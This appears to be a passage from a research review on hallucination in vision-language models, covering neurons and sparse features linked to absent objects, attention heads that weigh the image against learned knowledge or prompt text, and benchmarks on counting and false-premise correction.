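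The random control sets the same number of neurons to zero but may disturb the model less. The high-scoring neurons are strongly active at absent words, while a randomly chosen neuron may be nearly inactive, so setting it to zero would change little. Neurons with equally large activations but low sensitivity scores would make a fairer comparison. The researchers also used the same questions to select the neurons and to test them.

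Selecting neurons only from correctly answered questions creates another problem, because in those questions an absent word always leads to "No" and a fitting word to "Yes". A neuron could therefore score highly by tracking the model's upcoming answer rather than whether the word fits the image. Kim and colleagues partly address this by plotting activations for questions that the models got wrong. The neurons were still highly active at absent words, even when the probability of "No" was low. This makes it less likely that they only track the upcoming answer, but it also means that the models often don't answer "No" even when these neurons are active.

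### A detector built on the neurons

Kim and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of the high-scoring neurons. In the implementation, the detector is a small network with a hidden layer of 128 units, although the paper's main text calls it a linear classifier. It can therefore combine the activations in ways that the model may not. For yes-or-no questions, the detector replaces the model's answer with "No" if it flags any word in the question as absent and with "Yes" otherwise.

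The table shows overall accuracy before and after this replacement. VA-QA has the questions about the image pairs, and R-Bench has questions about relations between objects. The absent objects in one POPE column are chosen at random, and those in the other are chosen because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

| Model | VA-QA | R-Bench | POPE, random | POPE, often seen together |
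|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.6 → 83.5% | 67.6 → 70.8% | 89.7 → 88.1% | 79.8 → 84.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 80.2 → 85.2% | 73.8 → 72.6% | 92.5 → 88.5% | 85.3 → 85.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 74.7 → 83.0% | 72.2 → 74.9% | 83.4 → 85.5% | 73.8 → 83.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 76.9 → 87.5% | 71.0 → 74.5% | 83.9 → 85.8% | 74.9 → 82.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 80.0 → 87.1% | 75.3 → 76.5% | 90.9 → 87.1% | 86.8 → 85.5% |
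| Gemma-3-12B | 83.5 → 84.6% | 77.8 → 75.6% | 87.1 → 87.1% | 82.2 → 84.0% |

The detector helped every model on VA-QA, the set it came from, but results on the other tests were mixed. Models that often accepted absent objects gained the most. Gemma-3-12B, which was already good at answering "No", gained one point on VA-QA and lost two on R-Bench. On POPE, the detector also rejected 21% to 28% of the objects that were in the picture, more than any of the models did without it. This may be because Kim and colleagues chose image pairs with obvious differences, whereas an object in POPE can be small or partly hidden.

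The detector is also less reliable on questions that the model gets wrong. On questions that the models had answered correctly, it was 97% to 99% accurate. Across all the VA-QA questions, it correctly rejected 77.5% of the absent words for LLaVA-1.5, which had rejected 48.0% by itself. If the detector was nearly always right about the words that LLaVA-1.5 had rejected, it caught only about 60% of the absent words that the model had missed. The neurons' activity can therefore help identify the model's errors, but it does not signal absence as consistently as the researchers suggest.

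Kim and colleagues also report gains on SEED-Bench, a broader test whose multiple-choice questions they turned into yes-or-no questions, one for each option. With four options, the answer is "No" for three of them, so a system that always said "No" would score 75%. Most of the detector's results are below that. For InstructBLIP on questions about text in images, overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.0%, while accuracy on the "Yes" questions fell from 19.0% to 3.6%. Improvements like this come largely from answering "No" more often.

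In captions, the system checks each word after the model produces it and replaces the word if the detector flags it. CHAIR's caption-level score (lower is better) fell from 65.2 to 49.4 for InstructBLIP but only from 60.0 to 58.6 for LLaVA-1.5. The captions of the newer Qwen2.5-VL models became 18% to 23% shorter, which would remove some errors even without the replacements. The researchers also found that the neurons' activations weaken as a caption gets longer, so they hid all but the most recent sentence from the model when reading the neurons.

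### Absence, mismatch or surprise?

The name "visual absence-aware" may be too narrow. Many of the pairs differ in a verb, so the neurons also respond to "standing" when the woman in the picture is doing something else. And they may not respond to every absent object. Kim and colleagues tested the detector on questions about what things are for, such as a picture of an empty hanger with the question "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" The right answer is "Yes", although no clothes are visible. The method got 90% to 98% of these questions right in the three models tested, so the detector must usually not have flagged words like "clothes". A neuron that only registered whether clothes were visible should have been active here. A mismatch between the picture and what the question suggests about it explains this result better than simple absence does.

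The neurons might also respond to unexpected words. After an image of overalls and the words "Is the woman wearing a denim", "dress" is less likely than "overalls", so a neuron that reacted to surprise would get a high sensitivity score. POPE partly tests this, because the scene makes some of its absent objects likely. With LLaVA-1.5, the detector rejected 91.5% of these and 97.5% of absent objects chosen at random. Surprise may contribute, but it can't easily explain why the detector catches so many plausible absent objects.

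A text-only control would help separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the photograph with the sentence "The woman is wearing overalls" and then ask about a dress. If the same neurons became active, they would be comparing the question with its context in general, whether image or text.

Even a reliable mismatch signal would detect only some kinds of missing evidence. It could detect the false premise in "What colour is the woman's denim dress?", but "Who made the overalls?" contains no word that conflicts with the picture. Most of the unanswerable questions in He and Chen's benchmark are like the second, because they concern visible things that are too small or partly hidden.

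### Sparse features that track errors

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner signals. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, asked models 10,000 questions about whether an object was in an image, half about objects that were there and half about likely objects that were not. For each feature, they calculated

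separation score = share of correct answers where the feature is active − share of wrong answers where it is active

They named the highest-scoring feature the visual understanding feature. It separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93. The score selects a feature associated with being right, whatever the reason, rather than with object presence. Although the questions used to find it were about object presence, a correct answer can be "Yes" to a visible object or "No" to a missing one.

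Strengthening that one feature in LLaVA-1.6 reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 31.2% to 21.4%. Strengthening random features left it at 31.0% on average, and strengthening the feature most associated with wrong answers raised it to 38.0%. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell from 40.0% to 20.2%. Steering also moved attention from the question to the image, so the feature may affect how much the model uses the image without checking any particular word against it. Steering helped much less on yes-or-no questions. On the hardest part of POPE, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.4% in LLaVA-1.6 and fell from 86.7% to 85.2% in Qwen2-VL.

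Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, selected features that were active when LLaVA-NeXT-8B named an object in a caption. They compared 1,784 mentions, half of them of invented objects, and set aside a tenth for testing. On the test mentions, the chosen features correlated only moderately with whether the object was invented (0.42 and −0.44). They then added the feature linked to real objects to the image tokens and subtracted the one linked to invented objects from the caption's words. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 29.6% to 25.2%.

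The same directions also reduced it in LLaVA-1.5, from 49.4% to 41.1%, and in InstructBLIP, from 45.4% to 38.5%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the features carry over between models. That would be surprising, because the models are built on different language models, and a direction in the hidden states of one may have no meaning in another. Adding random directions of the same size to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP would show whether the reduction there depends on what the features represent.

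As *NeuronEye* (2026) notes, both methods use the same fixed set of features for every question. They can make a model more cautious or more attentive to the image in general, but they don't identify which word the image doesn't support. The sparse features that Hasanov and colleagues linked to abstention are a separate set, chosen based on whether the model declined to answer.

### Tests on newer models

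No independent group appears to have repeated the neuron experiment, and Kim and colleagues' ablation covers only LLaVA-1.5. The closest causal work on newer models examines components much larger than neurons. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, two InternVL3 models, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on POPE. They added heavy noise to the image tokens, then restored the output of one whole attention or feed-forward component at a time and measured how much the answer changed.

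Some parts had a larger effect when the model correctly said "No", and others when it wrongly said "Yes". Weakening the latter reduced wrong "Yes" answers by 40% to 76%, while overall accuracy fell by no more than two points. Weakening randomly chosen parts tended to increase these errors slightly. Newer models therefore do have parts that promote invented objects. But each feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons, so the experiment can't show whether any of them respond to absent words.

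Liu and colleagues also found that the first group of parts, which normally supports the right answer, supported the wrong one when the model made an error. They conclude that these parts no longer represent the image faithfully when the model errs, which would conflict with Kim and colleagues' observation that absence neurons stay active during errors. But the restored activations came from a run where the model answered wrongly, so restoring any influential part would tend to bring back the wrong answer. The result therefore does not rule out a correct signal in some neurons within these parts.

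Changing individual neurons may not be enough to correct a model's answers. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B on construction scenes where a worker stood either near an excavator or at a safe distance. Probes of the models' internal states could distinguish the two arrangements, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91, yet the models called 74% and 100% of the safe scenes hazardous because they associate workers and excavators with danger. Interventions on neurons did not eliminate this bias. Both objects were in the picture, so a check for words naming absent objects would not have caught the error.

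## What decides between the image and what the model has learned?

In Zhou's construction scenes, a learned association overrode what the picture showed. Models also make the opposite mistake. When shown a picture of a blue strawberry, they usually answer "blue" if asked what colour it is, but they often also answer "blue" if asked what colour strawberries usually are.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 467 pictures of everyday objects, each in its real colour and in a wrong one. On "What color is this strawberry here?", switching to the wrong colour lowered a model's accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points. On "What color is a strawberry usually?", it lowered accuracy by 40 to 77 points.

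| Model | "Usually", real colour shown | "Usually", wrong colour shown | Pictures with both questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 212 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 80 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 121 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 177 |

The models could have got their high scores with real colours by reading "red" from the picture rather than remembering the usual colour. The last column counts the wrong-colour pictures for which a model answered "blue" to the "here" question and "red" to the "usually" question. The rest of the experiment uses only these pictures.

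### Swapping activations between two questions

To find out which parts of the network determine which colour the model answers with, Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed only the question. They used activation patching at the last token, where the model produces its answer, copying the output of one component at a time from the "here" run into the "usually" run, and vice versa. They patched whole layers, attention heads and feed-forward parts.

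They measured each replacement by its effect on the gap between the two colours' scores:

*D* = score of "red" − score of "blue"

restoration = (*D* after the swap − *D* before the swap) / (*D* in the donor run − *D* before the swap)

The donor run is the one that supplies the activation. Restoration is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it reproduces the donor run's gap in full.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 3 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run. The model answers "red" in the "usually" run. If swapping in one head's output from the "here" run lowers *D* to −1, restoration is (−1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.5. The answer changes to "blue", so this picture counts towards the flip rate, the share of pictures on which the swap changes the answer. If the swap lowered *D* only to 1, restoration would be 0.25 and the answer would still be "red".

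When the researchers swapped whole layers, most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting at least halfway through the network. Copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped half the answers at an earlier layer than copying the other way, by 3 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19 in LLaVA-NeXT. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the visual answer forms before the learned one. But the picture is the same in both runs, so the copied state may carry the request to report this particular strawberry's colour rather than the colour itself.

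### The heads that carry the learned answer

The researchers then compared each attention head's average restoration in the two directions and selected the heads that stood out by more than two standard deviations. "Promoting" heads move the answer towards that of the donor run, and "suppressing" heads move it away. Together they make up 2.5% to 4.8% of a model's heads. This percentage partly depends on the selection rule, since about 4.6% of any bell curve lies more than two standard deviations from its centre.

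Ablation gives better evidence that a few heads matter. Lietzow and colleagues zeroed the outputs of all the promoting heads at the last token and counted how often the answer switched to the competing colour.

| Model | Promoting heads removed | "Red" became "blue" on the "usually" question | "Blue" became "red" on the "here" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
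| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Removing the suppressing heads instead flipped at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one promoting head flipped 58.7% of them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no single head flipped more than 9.4%. Most of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed did not flip when any one head was removed, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect in that model.

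Removing selected feed-forward parts generally had a weaker effect, although it flipped 74.0% of the "usually" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers suggest that these parts amplify stored knowledge after the attention heads have triggered its use.

The selected heads appear to do two jobs. Lietzow and colleagues took the difference between each head's outputs under the two questions and converted it into scores for words. A few heads in late layers, which they call writing heads, placed the visible colour among the 20 top-scoring words for more than 80% of the pictures. These heads add the answer directly to the hidden state. Most of the other selected heads almost never placed the colour in the top 20, though they affected the answer. The researchers call these routing heads, because they seem to control which information reaches later layers.

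In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads moved about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question changed from "here" to "usually". In PaliGemma, the selected heads attended to the image about equally under both questions. Any routing in PaliGemma must therefore depend on what the heads take from the image tokens, which is harder to observe directly.

### Is the image really the default?

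Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it. Their choice of comparison favours this result because a head that reads the strawberry's colour may do so under both questions, in which case swapping its output between them would have little effect.

They therefore repeated the search with the question fixed and the picture changed from the real colour to the wrong one. Removing the heads they found this way flipped 1.8% to 40.6% of the visual answers, which they note is still well below the 68% to 96% of knowledge answers that flipped in the main experiment. In three of the five models, however, removing these new heads flipped more visual answers than knowledge answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it flipped 40.6% of visual answers and 1.4% of knowledge answers. So in some models visual answers also depend on particular heads,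 and the imbalance between the two kinds of answer is less general than the main result suggests.

The experiment also included only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. It therefore explains how a model can answer "red" when shown a blue strawberry, but only indirectly why it so often fails to. In the failures, the same heads may be too weak, or the model may not have treated "usually" as a request for general knowledge.

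Most of the evidence also comes from colour examples. A small extra test used odd scenes, such as a snowman in a desert, but had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. In that test, removing the promoting heads flipped 38% to 59% of knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. None of the models has more than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may resolve the conflict differently.

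### Heads that matter only in a conflict

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied a similar conflict by having models complete sentences. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding a picture of a wolf howling at the sun lowered the probability of "moon" to 17%, while "sun" had 26%.

The researchers estimated which of the two words each attention head favoured. In LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-12B, they selected the 20 heads that most favoured the word matching the picture (image heads) and the 20 that most favoured the word matching common knowledge (knowledge heads). In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads gave 61% of their attention to the image and the knowledge heads 29%. The researchers then changed both groups at once, at the last token:

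image heads: attention to the image × (1 − *λ*)

knowledge heads: attention to the text × (1 + *λ*)

Before the intervention, the common-knowledge word outscored the word matching the picture in 27% of LLaVA-NeXT's examples. Positive values of *λ* raised this to as much as 74%, and negative values lowered it to 16%. In Gemma-3, the share rose from 18% to 83%. Intervening on 100 random heads had little effect.

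These percentages compare only two words, and the model may output neither. In LLaVA-NeXT, the average rank of the common-knowledge word among possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st at *λ* = 3. At that setting, the image heads' attention to the image is multiplied by −2, so they subtract visual information, which never happens in normal use. These heads can shift the balance between the image and learned knowledge, but the experiment exaggerates how cleanly they control the answer.

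Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the image heads are needed for ordinary questions about whether an object is present. When they removed all of these heads' attention to the image, accuracy on 1,000 POPE questions stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma-3. Removing the whole image cut both to 50%. They conclude that the heads specifically resolve conflicts between the image and stored knowledge.

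The result shows that models can answer object questions without these heads, so a model probably doesn't need them to deny that the woman in overalls is wearing a dress. The result is weaker evidence that the heads do nothing in such cases, because the hundreds of other heads may supply the same information. The test also used *λ* = 1, while the conflict experiments went up to 3.

### When a caption contradicts the picture

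In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied conflicts between a picture and a caption, rather than between a picture and what the model has learned. They paired a picture of a dog, for example, with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the picture even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well at both tasks on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 it reported the picture correctly only 34.5% of the time. Which input prevails therefore depends on the model and the pictures.

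Some models encoded the conflict but still often reported the wrong source. On Pascal VOC, linear probes distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly in the final layers of all four models tested.

To find heads that affect the choice, the researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant between −10 and 10. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy after they multiplied the output of each of three heads by 10.

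| Head multiplied by 10 | Picture, Pascal VOC | Picture, CIFAR-10 | Caption, Pascal VOC | Caption, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% | 98.1% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% |

The router head generally favours whichever source the question asks for, while the other two heads each favour one source regardless of the question. Even with the router or image head amplified, the model still reported fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Amplifying a head tenfold also shows only what effect it can have, not how much it contributes in normal use.

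None of these three heads is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues selected in the same model. The different methods may partly explain the lack of overlap, but there is no evidence yet that one group of heads resolves every conflict. Text can also override the image through heads that copy a false detail from the prompt, which the next section covers.

### Why following the image is not the same as checking it

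When a model is shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries are in general, "blue" is the wrong answer. A model that always reports the visible colour makes this error by following the image, though it may look well grounded in the evidence. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that the question can't be answered from this picture, which isn't necessary for reporting the visible colour.

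The same default of passing on what the image shows offers little protection against fabrication. It gives a correct answer to "What colour is this strawberry here?" when the photograph is in colour. A black-and-white photograph has no colour to pass on, so the model needs some other process to decline to answer. Without one, it may answer "red" from stored knowledge.

None of the three head studies tested this, because every picture contained a competing answer and the experiments did not measure abstention. Researchers could test it by removing the promoting heads and asking the model for the strawberry's colour in a black-and-white photograph. The heads would be a cause of fabrication if the model then declined to answer instead of saying "red". If it named another colour, removing them would only have changed which colour it invented.

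### When learned expectations win

When asked about a picture of a wrongly coloured object, models sometimes give the object's usual colour. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on such pictures, including one of a blue banana. In the final layer, the visible colour scored higher than the usual one for 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model. Probes could read the visible colour about equally well whether or not it scored higher, so the failures did not come from missing colour information.

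In that study, copying the last token's hidden state from a run with a normally coloured object switched at most 1% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues flipped many answers by patching at the same position. The results may differ because the studies varied different inputs. If only the picture changes, later layers can still get the colour from the unpatched image tokens, but if only the question changes, the last token's state contains much of the information about what to report.

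A picture can even make a model rely more on stored knowledge. Suppose a model has to answer from a passage that falsely places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that in such cases, models fall back on what they have learned more often when the prompt shows the entity in an image than when it names it. Early attention to the passage suppresses the retrieval of stored facts in later feed-forward layers, but much more weakly when the entity is pictured than when it is named. Moving visual features from late layers into the first layers made the models behave more as they do with names, which suggests that they identify the pictured entity too late for the suppression to work.

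Learned expectations affect counting most clearly. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was about 1%.

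Newer models still often give the usual count instead of the one in the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Of the models' errors on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual count.

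Errors that cluster on the usual count show that the wrong answers come from what the model has learned, but not whether the model had extracted the correct count from the image. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that this clustering shows models favour knowledge over visible evidence, because poor counting would spread the errors over many numbers. But a model that can't make out the number of ears would also do well to guess two, since that is almost always right.

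They also tried to get models to use the evidence more fully. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation must come from recognising the animal in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

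In two models that the researchers examined more closely, attention to the relevant parts of the image was higher when the answers were correct. Strengthening that attention in the open models raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even though the researchers specified where to strengthen it and picked the best of 12 settings for each model. The models therefore underused some of the available evidence, but the gain is too small to show whether they had encoded the correct count in most of the failures.

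Models tend to rely on the image for colour and on learned knowledge for counting, perhaps partly because the evidence for colour is easier to read. A strawberry's colour covers the whole object, while an unusual count can depend on one small part. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, as in an animal with three legs instead of four, models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time. When the researchers added parts, the rate was only 22% to 36%. An extra leg is visible in the image, but a missing one leaves only a gap, and a model that answers "four" for the three-legged animal is reporting a leg the image does not show.

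## What happens when the prompt describes something the image does not show?

When a model says that a three-legged animal has four legs, the error comes from its training. The prompt can also cause this kind of error. A model that correctly counts three waterlilies in a picture may still describe four when asked to describe "the four waterlilies in the image". *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to a few attention heads.

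### Overstating the count

They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on pictures of two to nine objects. They first asked each model "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the pictures it counted correctly, which were 77% to 80% of the total. They then asked it to "Describe the *N* + *k* [objects] in the image", where *N* is the true count and *k* runs from 1 to 5. A program recorded the first number in each reply that wasn't negated, so "there are not four waterlilies but three" counted as three. Poor counting can't easily explain a wrong number, since the model had already counted these pictures correctly.

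When the image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they repeated the prompt's number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. With more than four objects, they repeated the prompt's number in nearly 80% to 90% of replies and almost never gave the true count. This was true whatever the size of the error, even when the prompt overstated the count by 10, 20 or 50. For example, one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

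LLaVA-OneVision resisted better than this range suggests. It repeated the prompt's number in 42.6% of all cases. More than half of the pictures it had counted correctly showed five or more objects, so its average rate of repeating the prompt's number for those pictures must be below 80%.

Rudman and colleagues suggest that models resist when they are confident in their own count. When simply asked for the count, the models gave the true number a high probability up to four objects. From five objects on, that probability fell and the probabilities of nearby numbers rose. The correlation between these probabilities and compliance with the prompt was 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Squaring these correlations shows that the probabilities account for about 14%, 21% and 1% of the variation in compliance.

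This is weak support for the confidence explanation. The paper does not make clear whether the correlation uses the probability of the true count or of the prompt's count, though the positive sign fits the prompt's count better. Confidence and compliance also change with the number of objects, so they would correlate even if confidence had no effect on compliance. A better test would compare pictures with the same number of objects and the same overstatement.

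### Finding the heads that carry the wrong number

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output at every token with that head's average over all tokens:

new output = (1/*T*) · Σ *H*ₜ

Here *H*ₜ is the head's output at token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. The head's contribution stays roughly the usual size but is the same at every token, so it can no longer convey that one particular token was a "4".

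They did this to one head at a time and counted how often the reply switched from the prompt's number to the true one. With the best single head, it switched in 38.9% of cases for Qwen2-VL, 31.2% for Janus-Pro and 49.0% for LLaVA-OneVision. They then removed the top heads in groups of different sizes and chose the best size for each model, which was ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three for Qwen2-VL. Removing ten heads from Qwen2-VL corrected only 3.4% of cases, compared with 67.1% for three, probably because the larger removal disrupted its ability to generate text.

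The table shows the replies to overstated prompts, averaged over all five error sizes. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones.

| Replies to overstated prompts | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's count, model unchanged | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Prompt's count, random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Prompt's count, selected heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
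| True count, model unchanged | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True count, random heads removed | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| True count, selected heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

These effects are far larger than those of the random heads. But not all of the avoided errors became correct counts. The share of replies with neither number rose from 5–12% to 19–26%, as the models more often gave no number or a different wrong one.

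Removing the heads barely hurt performance on other tasks. Accuracy on the plain counting question rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than one point in the other models. Scores changed by at most one point on POPE and by less than two on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. When told to repeat a given sentence if the image contained a named object, the models still did so with 96% to 100% accuracy. Some copying therefore does not require these heads, although this test involved no conflict between the text and the image.

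### Was the correct count there all along?

After the ablation, the models must have taken the true count from the image, because the prompt gave a wrong one. They therefore had the information needed for the right answer, but when the heads were intact, the number copied from the prompt overrode it.

It is less clear whether the unaltered model had computed "three" before it wrote "four". Removing the heads also increased attention to the image tokens, by as much as 12 percentage points in one early layer of LLaVA-OneVision, so the model may have counted the flowers only once the prompt's number had lost its influence. Researchers could check this by reading the true count from the unaltered model's hidden states while it processes a prompt that overstates the count.

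The form of the replies is good evidence that the models copied from the prompt. The number in the prompt was always written as a digit. Among Janus-Pro's replies that contained a number, 44.0% used a digit, and nearly all of those were wrong. Its correct counts were almost always written as words. After the ablation, only 2.8% of its replies that contained a number used a digit. But many wrong counts before the ablation were also written as words, especially in LLaVA-OneVision, so the models did not always copy the prompt's exact wording.

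The name "copying heads" describes this effect, but it fits some heads' attention patterns better than others. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, as a copying head might, while the top head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to image tokens. The ablation also averages each head's output at the prompt's tokens, which could blur the digit itself, so the model might rely on the picture because it no longer has a clear number to copy. Asking the altered model to repeat the number in the prompt would test this.

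Many of the heads are in the first layer, including seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten and five of Qwen2-VL's. These two models have different vision encoders but share a language model, Qwen2. Their top two heads are the same, and they share five of their top ten, which is hard to explain by chance because each model has hundreds of heads. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the mechanism comes mainly from the language model, not from the parts added for vision. Testing the same heads in Qwen2 alone, with a written description in place of the picture, would show whether the mechanism existed before visual training.

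A first-layer head acts before the model can do much to compare the prompt with the image. It is therefore more likely to pass on the prompt's content than to resolve a conflict between the two, unlike the later heads that help retrieve stored knowledge.

### The same heads and the wrong colour

Rudman and colleagues also tested these heads on colour, with prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. This test is important because they had selected the heads for their effect on counting.

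| Replies to the wrong colour | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's colour, model unchanged | 99.0% | 79.7% | 85.2% |
| Prompt's colour, selected heads removed | 4.8% | 20.3% | 44.6% |
| True colour, selected heads removed | 79.2% | 70.1% | 45.1% |
| No colour named, selected heads removed | 16.0% | 9.6% | 10.3% |

The heads affect more than object counts, though less of the effect transfers in Janus-Pro. Before the ablation, all three models accepted the wrong colour more often than the wrong count, even though a banana's colour is usually easier to see than the number of objects in a group. This is also a problem for the confidence explanation.

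### Is the model just following an instruction?

Rudman and colleagues reject the objection that a model describing four waterlilies is simply following the instruction "Describe the four waterlilies". A text-only model given that prompt would be right to write about four flowers, but they reply that their prompts specify "in the image" and that the models go on to describe additional objects that are not there.

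Given the wording, three is the right number to report. The claim about invented objects is based on example replies, because the automatic scoring uses only the first number. "The four waterlilies float on a pond" gets the same score as a detailed account of a fourth flower. Both are fabrications because they contain a false count, but the compliance rates don't show how often a model invented details about the extra flower.

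A model may also let a false description pass to be cooperative, because it is clear which object the user means. For example, someone might ask about "the purple banana" when the picture contains one yellow banana. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on such misdescriptions, using a ten-question conversation they wrote for each of 1,080 images. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat one error about its identity (a train becomes a "bus"), an attribute (red stripes become blue) or its location (left becomes right).

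The table gives the share of replies that corrected the error when it first appeared.

| Model | Wrong identity | Wrong attribute | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 80.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 81.5% | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 68.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 | 12.9% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 42.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 94.4% | 78.4% | 34.2% |

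Newer models did not consistently correct more errors. GPT-5 corrected far fewer than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 corrected more than GPT-5 but still fewer than GPT-4.1. The test's limit on output length, which was as low as 512 tokens for the GPT-5 models, could explain part of this. If hidden reasoning used some of those tokens, the limit may have cut some replies short.

A model can have a low correction rate without fabricating. When asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 answered that it appeared to be at a station platform, which may be true of the train in the image. Ma and colleagues therefore do not count a missing correction as an error. Their measure can't distinguish a model that noticed the mistake and ignored it from one that missed it. A model can also correct the user and still help. Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that a "cat" was a dog and then answered the question about its mouth.

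Models corrected wrong locations least often, perhaps because the location rarely affects which object the user means. In a small extra test with different wrong words, they again corrected locations least often, but the difference between the correction rates for identity and attribute was not reliable.

### Questions about objects that are not there

If an object is missing from the image, any detail the model gives about it is invented. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured how much a model's answers depend on whether the question asks if an object is present or assumes that it is. For each photograph, they chose one visible object, one unrelated absent object and one absent object that would fit the scene. For a picture of a baseball game with no cap in it, they asked whether there was a baseball cap and, in a separate question, which logo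 was on the batter's cap.

The table shows the results on one set of 3,000 photographs. The last column gives the share of replies that rejected the false assumption.

| Model | Visible object: says yes | Unrelated absent object: says no | Plausible absent object: says no | Plausible absent object, presence assumed: rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
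| Molmo-7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
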